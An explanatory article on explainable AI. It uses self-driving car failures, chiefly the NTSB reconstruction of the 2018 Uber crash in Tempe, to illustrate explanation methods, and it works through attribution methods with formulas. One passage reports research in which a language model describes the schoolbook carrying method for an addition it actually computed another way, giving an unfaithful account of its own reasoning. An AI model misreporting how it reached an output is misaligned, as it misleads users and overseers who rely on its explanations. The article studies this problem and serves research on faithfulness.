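# Explaining how AI systems perceive, plan and act, with self-driving car failures as the case

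## What explainable AI is and how a self-driving car decides

Explainable AI (XAI) is a field of research that studies how to give people reasons for an AI system's outputs, in a form they can check and use. People need these explanations because many current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on millions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can read those numbers as reasons. A self-driving car's software detects other road users, estimates where they will go, picks a path and operates the brakes. This makes self-driving cars a demanding case, because a mistake at any step can kill someone. After a car hits something it had detected, engineers need to find out which step went wrong and why.

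The software's structure determines how hard it is to find the step that failed. Finding out why it failed requires explanation methods, which differ a good deal in what they can reveal.

### What counts as an explanation

*Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) defines an explanation as any intelligible information that gives a reason, or part of one, for an outcome. Under this definition, which does not require the reason to be true, a log entry reading "braked for pedestrian" is an explanation, and so is a highlighted camera image.

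A post-hoc explanation is computed after the fact for a finished model that nobody can read, such as a network with fifty million parameters. A common form is attribution, which assigns each element of the input (a pixel, a laser point, a detected object) a number for its share in the output. On a camera image, these numbers form a heat map. The alternative is a model that is interpretable by design, meaning that a person can read its working steps. An example is a list of five if-then rules for yielding at a crossing.

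Explanations also differ in scope. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) distinguishes local explanations of a single output from global explanations of a model's overall behavior. A local explanation could cover why the car braked at a particular crossing, while a global one could cover how the detector's confidence falls with distance over all recorded drives. Crash analysis starts with a local question, but a repair has to work at more than one crossing, so the engineer usually needs both.

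*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's "faithfulness", how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process, from its "plausibility", how convincing people find it. An explanation can have either property without the other. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example. Researchers traced the computation of the company's language model Claude as it added 36 and 59, and found parallel paths, one approximating the total and one working out the last digit. When a user asks how it reached 95, the model outputs the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That explanation is plausible because most people learn to add that way, but it is unfaithful because the traced computation was different. The tracing method captures only a fraction of what the network computes, so the researchers'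 own account is also partial. A driving system could likewise display a plausible explanation, such as "slowing for the pedestrian", when the network had in fact responded to the brake lights of the car ahead.

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed work from philosophy and psychology and concluded that people usually ask why an event P happened instead of some other event Q, and rarely ask about P alone. A contrastive explanation answers that kind of question. If someone asks "Why did the car brake rather than change lanes?", a good answer is "because a cyclist occupied the left lane". The answer can leave out facts that would have been true of either maneuver.

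A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different output. In the standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000, and the explanation is that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. If a model *f* gives the output *p* for the input values *v*, the task is to find values *v′*, as close to *v* as possible, for which *f* gives a different output *p′*. Much of the appeal is that this doesn't require looking inside *f*. However, there are usually several possible *v′*, and the closest is not always the most useful. For a car, the change may also be to the system itself, such as a newer version of the detector.

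Writers often confuse contrastive and counterfactual explanations. According to *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), a counterfactual explores how a minimal change of input could lead to another outcome, while a contrastive explanation clarifies the difference between two outcomes. The distinction is less clear when a system has only two possible outputs, brake or don't brake, but a planner that picks among dozens of paths needs both kinds of explanation.

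### One scene in a modular car

In a modular system, separate parts handle perception, prediction, planning and control, and each passes a readable output to the next. Suppose a car is traveling at 12 meters per second (about 43 km/h) and approaching a delivery van at the right-hand curb when a woman steps out from behind the van, 30 meters ahead of the car. The numbers are invented, but the order of the steps is typical.

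A self-driving car first collects data from its sensors. Cameras record images, lidar measures distances by timing laser pulses, and radar measures distance and speed with radio waves. This raw data consists of pixels, points and echoes, and the car's software still has to identify objects such as pedestrians in it. Another function, localization, estimates where the car is on the road.

Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects with their classes, positions and speeds. A new entry might be a pedestrian 30 meters ahead and 3 meters to the right of the center of the car's path, moving left at 1.5 meters per second.

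Prediction estimates where each object will go next. At her present speed, the woman will reach the middle of the car's path in 2 seconds. If the car holds its speed, it will get there in 2.5 seconds, when she will be 0.75 meters past the middle and still in front of the left headlight.

The planner compares candidate trajectories, each a path and speed for the car over the next few seconds. Holding speed would end in a collision, and swerving left would put the car in front of oncoming traffic. Braking at 3 meters per second squared would stop the car in *v*²/(2*a*) = 144/6 = 24 meters, 6 meters short of her, so the planner selects that trajectory.

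Control, or action, carries out the plan through the steering, brakes and throttle. Here it converts the planned deceleration into a brake command and raises brake pressure if the car slows less than planned.

Now suppose the car hits her anyway. If the logs are complete, the engineer can go through the outputs in order and look for the first wrong one.

| Part | Correct output in this scene | A wrong output that could lead to the crash |
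|---|---|---|
| Perception | Pedestrian at 30 m, moving left at 1.5 m/s | No object, or a static object beside the van |
| Prediction | Reaches the middle of the car's path in 2 s | Walks along the curb |
| Planning | Brake at 3 m/s², stop after 24 m | Hold 12 m/s |
| Control | Brake pressure for 3 m/s² | Too little pressure, or pressure too late |

This is the first step in root cause analysis, the search for the faults without which a failure would not have happened. A failure can have several such faults, and an early one can cause a later one. In the fatal Tempe crash of 2018, for example, the system kept changing an object's label, which made its prediction of the object's path wrong.

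An object list in the logs can show that perception reported a static object where a woman was walking, but not why. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) describes neural networks as the predominant approach to the problems of automated driving, and their size and abstraction make their outputs uninterpretable. So the data passed between a modular car's parts can be read, but post-hoc methods are often needed to explain how each part produced its output.

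### What end-to-end networks merge

An end-to-end system replaces the chain with a single trained network that maps sensor data to a trajectory, or directly to steering and braking. In the scene with the van, camera images go in and a brake command comes out. Some of the network's activations (the numbers that each layer passes to the next) may well correspond to the woman and her likely path, but they are spread over many units and have no labels.

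The readable object list, predicted paths and rejected candidates are gone, along with the planner's reasons for rejecting those candidates. If the car fails to brake, engineers can no longer tell from its record whether the network missed the woman, mispredicted her path, or detected her and predicted her path correctly but still produced a trajectory through her. Each of these faults needs a different repair.

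Some developers train an end-to-end network to output an object list and predicted paths along with the car's trajectory. These extra outputs help, but the trajectory need not depend on them. The network can list a pedestrian correctly yet compute the trajectory from other information, so the problem of faithfulness remains.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in images and text and produces both text and driving actions with a single network. It might print "pedestrian stepping out from behind the van, braking" along with the trajectory. The text restores a convenient, readable output, but it comes from the same opaque network as the trajectory. Even when the network generates the sentence before the trajectory, the design alone does not guarantee that the sentence influenced the trajectory, so researchers have to test for it.

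### From expert systems to the DARPA program

Early AI did not have this difficulty in the same form. Expert systems, the first commercially useful AI programs, reached conclusions by applying explicit rules and could list the rules they had applied. Wachter and colleagues cite the example of a program that is asked why a tax cut is appropriate. It answers that the preconditions for a tax cut are high inflation and trade deficits, and that current conditions include both.

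These traces were faithful, but Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that a summary of a system's inner workings was often not a sufficient explanation for the user, and that the systems were too brittle for real-world complexity. Machine learning then produced models that performed much better but had no rules to list.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, made explanation a funding priority. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, presented the plan to prospective bidders that August; research began in May 2017 and the program ended in 2021. DARPA wanted systems that could explain their rationale, characterize their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they would behave in future. Its teams pursued three strategies:

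- changing deep networks so that they learn more readable features or generate explanations themselves;
- training models with a more structured, interpretable or causal form;
- experimenting on a black box from the outside to infer an approximate, readable model of it.

Eleven teams built systems, and one, at the University of California, Berkeley, worked on vehicle control. The evaluation plan compared people working with full explanations, partial explanations, no explanations, and a conventional system as a baseline. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* later summarized user studies with 12,700 participants. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, particularly in edge cases, and they improved performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. The mental effort of interpreting an explanation could also make performance worse. Turek reports these takeaways without effect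 sizes, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

### Who needs the explanation

DARPA aimed its explainable AI work at end users, such as an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle on a route and has to know when to rely on it. Omeiza and colleagues divide the audience for driving explanations into end users (including passengers and pedestrians), technical groups, and a third group of regulators and insurers.

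A passenger mostly wants to know whether to worry, and a one-sentence explanation may be enough. Investigators need evidence, which the survey illustrates with the "Molly problem", a case posed by the International Telecommunication Union. In this case, an empty self-driving car hits a girl crossing the road alone, nobody sees it, and the only account of what happened is whatever the vehicle recorded. Regulators need to know whether the system as a whole complies with the rules.

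Developers need more detailed and more faithful explanations than anyone else because they have to change the system. A comforting but false explanation may not harm a passenger on a given trip, but a developer who believes it could spend months repairing the wrong part. Developers therefore come first in what follows.

### Explain the black box, or replace it

Some researchers doubt that post-hoc explanation is useful when the stakes are high. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that developers should use interpretable models instead. Her central argument is that an explanation completely faithful to what the model computes would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. Any separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the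 user cannot tell which cases those are.

A second model built to explain a program can match its outputs and still misstate how it works. Rudin gives the example of a program that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, using age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a second model could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule based on race, even though the program doesn't use race. A second model also makes troubleshooting harder, because either model may be at fault.

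Rudin disputes the usual defense of black boxes, that they are more accurate. DARPA's 2016 announcement included a chart in which performance falls as explainability rises, but she objects that it isn't based on data, and Gunning and Aha label their own version "notional". On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, she found that algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results let the team correct the data and improve performance significantly. A three-rule model using age and past crimes also predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial score that takes more than 130 factors.

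These are strong cases, but they involve tables with meaningful columns. Rudin grants that deep learning has major performance gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there, though she thinks developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. Her best evidence applies only weakly to a car's perception, because perception starts from pixels and laser points. It applies better to a modular planner, whose inputs are already objects with positions and speeds.

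*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) points out that engineers cannot retrofit interpretability by design to an existing system, but post-hoc tools can help them inspect and debug it. A company with cars already on the road is in this position. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that the claim that a method is "inherently interpretable" also needs testing. Researchers had treated attention, a mechanism that weights parts of a network's input, as interpretable until later experiments cast doubt on its faithfulness. Because every explanation simplifies, Jacovi and Goldberg also propose grading faithfulness by degrees and asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given model and kind of input.

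*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that post-hoc explanations, though approximations, can still produce scientific knowledge if researchers use them to form hypotheses and then test those hypotheses. Testing matters because widely used attribution methods can fail to beat random guessing when people use them to infer a model's behavior, according to a proof Oh cites.

Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations by their effects on users. They cite an experiment in which radiologists working with an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when the system also highlighted regions of the X-ray. That gain matters to a hospital, but an engineer can't infer from it that the highlights reflect the system's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg had already shown why. They imagine a text model that highlights random content words when its output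 is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking explanations and would perform better, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

It also matters who is explaining to whom. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) sides with Rudin where the two parties' interests conflict, because a complicated black box has no single true reason that an outsider could check the explanation against, which makes the explanation hard to contest. This criticism applies to a company explaining a crash to a regulator, but much less to the company's own engineers, who have nothing to gain from fooling themselves.

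The engineers also have access to the model, so they can test an explanation instead of judging whether it looks plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg describe one such test, erasure, which removes the supposedly important part of the input to see whether the output changes. If an explanation attributes the braking to the woman by the van, an engineer can delete her from the recording and run the network again. If the network still brakes, the explanation was probably wrong.

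## How a self-driving car misread a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across N. Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with lidar, radar, cameras and its own driving software. It was driving itself, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The road was dry and had street lighting, and the woman was crossing where there was no crosswalk.

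The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists the main outputs of the car's modular software moment by moment.

### The last six seconds

The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 meters) ahead, walking from the median on the left toward the car's lane on the right. The software tracked her until the car hit her, but it mislabeled her, which was its first error. It could label an object a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown, and it never labeled her a pedestrian.

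| Seconds before impact | Car's speed | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
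| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner produced a path around the woman to the right. By 1.2 seconds that path was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. It then suppressed braking for one second. At 0.2 seconds it sounded an alert and began planning a gradual slowdown. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

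The car slowed by about 5 mph as it approached the pedestrian, but it was slowing for a right turn at the next intersection, not in response to her.

### How wrong labels became a wrong path

A wrong label doesn't have to cause a crash. A car that tracks an object moving steadily toward its lane can brake without identifying it. Uber's software couldn't do this reliably because its designers had made path prediction depend on the label.

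The software predicted an object's path from its goal and its tracking history. The goal was the movement typical of the object's class, so a vehicle in a travel lane would normally continue along that lane. The tracking history was the set of places where the software had already detected the object. Whenever the woman's label changed, the software stopped using her tracking history and treated her as a newly detected object. This is why many of the new labels in the table come with a static prediction, and why a prediction of movement appears only after a label has lasted for a moment.

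The software assigned no goal to objects it labeled "other". It treated their current position as permanent and considered them possible obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path. From 5.2 to 4.2 seconds before impact, it labeled the woman "other" and predicted that she would stay where she was.

The lost history doesn't fully explain the wrong prediction. Her label stayed "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, so the software had about a second of history of her walking across the road. It still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. Presumably the goal it assigned to a bicycle in a lane outweighed her sideways movement, although the NTSB does not describe how the software weighed the two.

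The designers also had not programmed the software to assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. The software could predict such a crossing from a person's measured velocity, but only while it continuously labeled that person a pedestrian. It never gave the woman that label, so the missing goal did not directly affect her predicted path. The omission is still hard to excuse, because Uber's cars had traveled the route about 50,000 times, Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, and the operators told investigators that they encountered them.

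### Why the car did not brake

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes) above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked that the hazard was real and calculated another path. Uber called this action suppression and used it to keep false alarms from causing violent maneuvers. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

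If the hazard remained after that second, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this could still prevent the collision. If it couldn't, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

The following calculations, which are not the NTSB's, use the speeds in the table to estimate the car's stopping distance, ignoring any delay in the brakes. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was traveling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 m/s. Braking at 7 m/s², it needed *v*²/(2*a*) = 19.3²/14, or about 27 meters, to stop, but it had only about 22 meters left. The jerk limit increased the stopping distance. If deceleration can grow by only 5 m/s² each second, it takes 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², which is longer than the time remaining. With this limit, and starting from no braking, the car needed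 about 40 meters to stop.

Braking would still have helped. If the car had immediately braked at 7 m/s², it would have reached the woman at about 18 mph instead of 39. The Tempe police determined that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or 9 m/s², on that stretch of road, which gives a stopping distance of about 21 meters. That would have left a margin of one meter, probably too little for real brakes to stop the car in time. Still, much of the shortfall in stopping ability clearly came from Uber's limits on braking rather than from the tires or the road.

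The car could easily have stopped earlier in the sequence. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 243 feet (74 meters) away and needed to decelerate at only about 3 m/s². At 2.5 seconds, it had about 48 meters left and could still have stopped in about 42 without exceeding either limit. If the software had predicted her path correctly at either moment, there would have been no emergency and no action suppression.

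The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber had set to switch off whenever the test software was driving. According to both companies, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misinterpret each other's signals, and the brake module had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. In 17, its system slowed the car enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, which favors its product. However, Thatcham Research, a British organization, tested the same model of car on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

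### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause, rather than any of these software faults. She failed to monitor them because her cell phone distracted her throughout the trip. Records from the phone's video application show that it was streaming a television show. The inward-facing camera recorded her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it.

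The car's operator could have seen the woman in time. Four nights after the crash, police placed an officer of similar height, in similar clothing, on the road with a bicycle. A colleague driving the same car slowly toward her could see her from 637 feet away. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start braking or steering in time to prevent the crash.

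The NTSB put the operator first among the causes, despite the software's errors, because a system under development is bound to fail sometimes and safety depends on the layers of protection around it. Uber had removed several of these layers. It had switched off Volvo's emergency braking, and in the autumn of 2017 it had gone from two operators per car to one. Supervisors had cameras to monitor operators but rarely reviewed the video. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight as contributing factors, along with its lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. It attributed all of these to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving group had over 1,000 employees but no safety division or dedicated safety manager. Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing also contributed, as did the woman's decision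 to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs.

A root cause analysis can include both the technical account and the account of the operator. Both involve the design of action suppression. For that one second, Uber's software relied on the operator to act, but it didn't alert her until 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to stop the car.

### Where the explanation came from

Investigators worked this out without heat maps or any other XAI method. Uber gave them a summary of the logged data and, at their request, a playback of the sensor data. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the technical report behind the main one, explains the software's behavior by comparing that record with a description of the software's design. For example, the log shows that 2.6 seconds before impact, the software predicted that the pedestrian would stay still. The design explains this prediction,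 because the software discarded an object's tracking history whenever its label changed, and the label had just changed. An engineer could test this explanation by changing that rule and running the recording again.

Most of the evidence came from Uber, the company under investigation. The NTSB checked Uber's data on the car's speed and motion against Volvo's own recorders, and the data matched. For the labels and predicted paths, the NTSB had only Uber's data, and Uber's chief of staff was one of three members of the group responsible for the technical report. That arrangement deserves some suspicion, although the resulting account is unfavorable to Uber.

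The explanation also leaves out why the software labeled a woman walking beside a bicycle as "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", though it covers what the software did with those labels. In one passage the NTSB writes that the software never classified her as a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk. This is doubtful, since the design rule about crosswalks governed goals, not labels. Elsewhere the NTSB says only that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system. Darkness may have contributed, since she becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about 2 seconds before impact, but it doesn't explain the lidar's changing labels. Finding the cause would have required examining the classifier itself.

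### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed that December, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed most of the rules described above:

- The software keeps an object's tracking history when its label changes.
- It can assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.
- Action suppression is gone, and the software brakes in an emergency even if it can only soften the crash.
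- The jerk limit is 20 m/s³ instead of 5.
- Volvo's emergency braking stays on, after Uber moved its radars to another frequency and the two companies agreed on which braking command takes priority.

Uber also put a second operator back in each car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. The company reported no rise in false alarms after dropping action suppression. This is only partly reassuring, because Uber was now testing at little more than half its former top speed.

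By the same rough arithmetic, the new jerk limit would shorten the stopping distance at 43.2 mph from about 40 meters to about 30. Only 22 meters were available, so the braking changes alone would have made the crash less severe but would not have prevented it. To prevent it, the software would have had to predict the woman's path earlier.

When the agency asked what difference the changes would have made, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. Uber reported that the new version detected the woman and correctly labeled her a pedestrian at about 88 meters, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. The software also predicted that she would cross into the car's path and began braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, which would have prevented the crash.

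This is a counterfactual explanation that changes the system rather than the scene. Uber ran the simulation itself, and the NTSB presents the result as Uber's report. The new version also contained changes besides those listed, so the result cannot show which change saved the woman in the simulation. Finding out would require replaying the scene with one change at a time. The correct label is especially hard to explain. The NTSB mentions a change in how the software combines sensor data, but describes nothing that would explain why the software now labeled her a "pedestrian" instead of a "vehicle" or "bicycle".

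### Obstacles that later cars misread

Public records of later cases usually contain less explanation. When a company recalls driving software in the United States, it files a short defect report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The form has a field for the cause, but companies can leave it empty.

On May 21, 2024, an empty car from the robotaxi company Waymo hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix. The Robot Report, a robotics news site, gave the speed as 8 mph and noted that the poles stood level with the road instead of on a curb. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covered 672 vehicles, names four conditions that together could lead to such a collision:

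- the pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface;
- perception gave the pole a "low damage score", apparently an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do;
- the pole lay in the car's intended path;
- nothing else nearby would have made the car steer clear.

Waymo corrected both the software and the map. As in the Tempe account, no single condition on the list was enough to cause a crash, but here the cause is recorded as "not reported". A blog post, *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), objected that nobody had explained how a low damage score for utility poles got through peer review, simulation and road testing.

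In the next case, it is unclear whether perception or planning failed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers to the way the software detected the object or the way it responded to the detection. NHTSA had cited seven such collisions, and Waymo told it of nine more; none of them injured anyone. Waymo was already working on the problem when NHTSA opened its investigation in May 2024. It finished installing the new software on its cars in December 2024 and filed the recall, for 1,212 vehicles, in May 2025. Waymo says the update "significantly reduced" the likelihood of these collisions.

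Avride's self-driving cars, which carry passengers on Uber's platform in Dallas, still had operators on board when they began to crash. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened an investigation in May of that year, counts 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin and one alleged minor injury. Regulators watched video of each crash. In some, the cars changed lanes into other vehicles or failed to slow for them, and in others they hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane.

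Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), filed in August for 223 vehicles, covers only the unsafe lane changes and other sideways maneuvers, not the stationary objects. Its stated cause is that in some scenarios the software may carry out "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence", which describes the behavior but doesn't explain it. Avride restricted lane changes when the software identifies a possible conflict. It also acknowledged that the maneuvers could leave an operator too little time to intervene, and in July 2026 it released an update that warns the operator of a possible collision.

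## Explaining perception with heat maps

The NTSB's account of the Tempe crash does not explain why the classifier chose each label. Attribution methods are meant to provide this kind of explanation by dividing an output, such as the score for "pedestrian", among the parts of the input.

Two attribution methods can produce different heat maps for the same network and the same image, because each measures something different about the score. An engineer has to know the method's formula to know what a bright patch means.

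### Gradients, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients

Let *s*(*x*) be a network's pedestrian score for an image *x* with pixel values *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on. The simplest attribution for pixel *i* is the gradient:

gradient(*i*) = ∂*s*/∂*x*ᵢ

This is the rate at which the score would change if pixel *i* became slightly brighter and every other pixel stayed the same. Software for training networks already computes gradients, and a map of the whole image takes only one forward and one backward pass through the network.

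The gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, so a heat map based on it can mislead. Suppose the score depends on the contrast *c* between a woman's silhouette and the road. The score is 1.8*c* until *c* reaches 0.5, then stays at 0.9. If the woman is in plain view, with *c* = 1, the gradient is zero, because a slightly fainter silhouette would still score 0.9. The map would be blank at the silhouette, even though the silhouette alone produces the score.

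Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017, uses a layer inside the network instead of the pixels. Many vision networks slide small filters across the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the score over all the cells of feature map *A*ₖ to get a weight *w*ₖ, then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative values to zero:

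heat map = max(0, Σₖ *w*ₖ*A*ₖ)

For example, at the cell covering the woman, a filter for upright limbs might have a value of 2.0 and a weight of 0.3, and a filter for wheels a value of 1.5 and a weight of −0.2. The cell's value is then 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. The map is much less noisy than a gradient map but much coarser. If the layer has 20 cells across an image 640 pixels wide, each cell covers 32 pixels, which is wider than many distant pedestrians.

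Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), deals with the blank silhouette by starting from a baseline image *x*′, often a black one, and changing it gradually into the real image. The method averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

IG(*i*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*s*(*x*′ + *t*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ d*t*

In the silhouette example, the gradient is 1.8 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.9. Multiplying that by the change in contrast, which is 1, gives the silhouette a share of 0.9, the full score. In general, the shares of all the pixels sum to *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*′), the change in output between the baseline and the real image. Researchers call this property completeness.

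However, the shares depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, any black pixel in the real image has *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ = 0 and gets no share. If a pedestrian in a black coat stood against a bright wall, the pixels showing her would get almost none of the credit for the detection.

### Shapley values and LIME

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In attribution, the players are parts of the input. Let *v*(*S*) be the score when only the cues in the set *S* are present, and let *K* be the number of cues. The share of cue *k* is

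*φ*(*k*) = Σ |*S*|! (*K* − |*S*| − 1)!/*K*! × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*k*}) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *k*. The square brackets hold the amount that *k* adds to the cues already present. The fraction in front makes every order of adding the cues count equally.

Suppose a detector scores a person pushing a bicycle, and the cues are the human shape and the bicycle. These scores are invented:

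| Cues present | Score for "pedestrian" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Human shape only | 0.50 |
| Bicycle only | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.30 |

The two cues can be added in either order. The human shape adds 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 if it comes first and 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25 if it comes second, so its share is the average, +0.325. The bicycle adds 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05 if it comes first and 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20 if it comes second, so its share is −0.125. The two shares sum to 0.20, the difference between the score with both cues and the score with neither. Shapley values therefore have the completeness property too.

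The bicycle's negative share would be a useful clue in a case like Tempe, where the software never labeled a woman with a bicycle as a pedestrian. But the share of −0.125 is an average. The bicycle lowers the score by 0.05 when it is alone and by 0.20 when it is next to a person. The engineer is investigating a scene with a person in it, so the average understates the bicycle's effect there.

The amount of computation also doubles with each added cue. With *K* cues there are 2ᴷ combinations, so dividing an image into 20 regions would require 1,048,576 runs of the network. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, makes Shapley values practical by approximating them, for example from a sample of combinations. Somebody also has to define what "absent" means for part of an image. The network needs a value for every pixel, so the bicycle has to be replaced with something, such as gray,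 a blur or a patch of road, and the shares depend on which is chosen.

LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) also hides parts of the image. It divides the image into patches of similar pixels, hides random selections of them, records the scores, and fits a linear formula that predicts the score based on which patches are visible. The formula's coefficients are the attributions. If the four scores above are weighted equally, the coefficients are +0.325 and −0.125, the same as the Shapley values. But LIME gives more weight to versions that resemble the original image, which moves the coefficients toward +0.25 and −0.20, the effects of each cue when the other is present. These values may be closer to what the engineer wants to know, although a linear formula can't reproduce all four scores.

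### Random masks for object detectors

These methods all explain a single number, but an object detector produces a list of boxes, each with a position and a set of class probabilities. When part of the image is hidden, the boxes can move, merge or disappear, so it isn't obvious which number to compare with the original.

Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, proposed a method called D-RISE to deal with this. It extends the random masking that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in *RISE* (2018) for image classifiers, and it needs only the detector's inputs and outputs:

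1. Choose a target, meaning the box and class to explain.
2. Generate several thousand random masks. Each begins as a coarse grid, typically 16 by 16, in which every cell has a 50% chance of being visible. The software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image and shifts it by a random amount.
3. Run the detector on each masked image and compare every box it proposes with the target.
4. Use the similarity of the closest match as the mask's weight.
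5. Multiply each mask by its weight and add them all up.

The similarity between the target and a proposed box is a product of three numbers:

similarity = IoU × class similarity × objectness

IoU, or intersection over union, is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so it is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. Class similarity compares the two sets of class probabilities. Objectness is the detector's estimate that the box contains an object, and the formula omits it for detectors that don't produce one.

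Suppose one mask leaves a woman's head and shoulders visible, and the closest box has the values 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, giving the mask a weight of 0.65. Another mask hides her head and shoulders, and the values fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, giving a weight of 0.04. Over thousands of masks, the pixels of her head and shoulders build up a higher total than the other pixels.

With 5,000 masks, D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN, two common detectors. This is far too slow for a moving car but acceptable for analyzing a crash.

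Petsiuk and colleagues found that detectors often relied on pixels outside an object's bounding box. For instance, the faucet helped a detector find a sink, and ski poles helped it find skis. When a detector labels an object wrongly, an engineer can compute one heat map for the correct class and another for the predicted class, then subtract one from the other. In one image, this showed that the surroundings had led a detector to label a television a microwave. Grad-CAM, applied to a single class score in YOLOv3, highlighted every object of a similar category instead of the one being explained.

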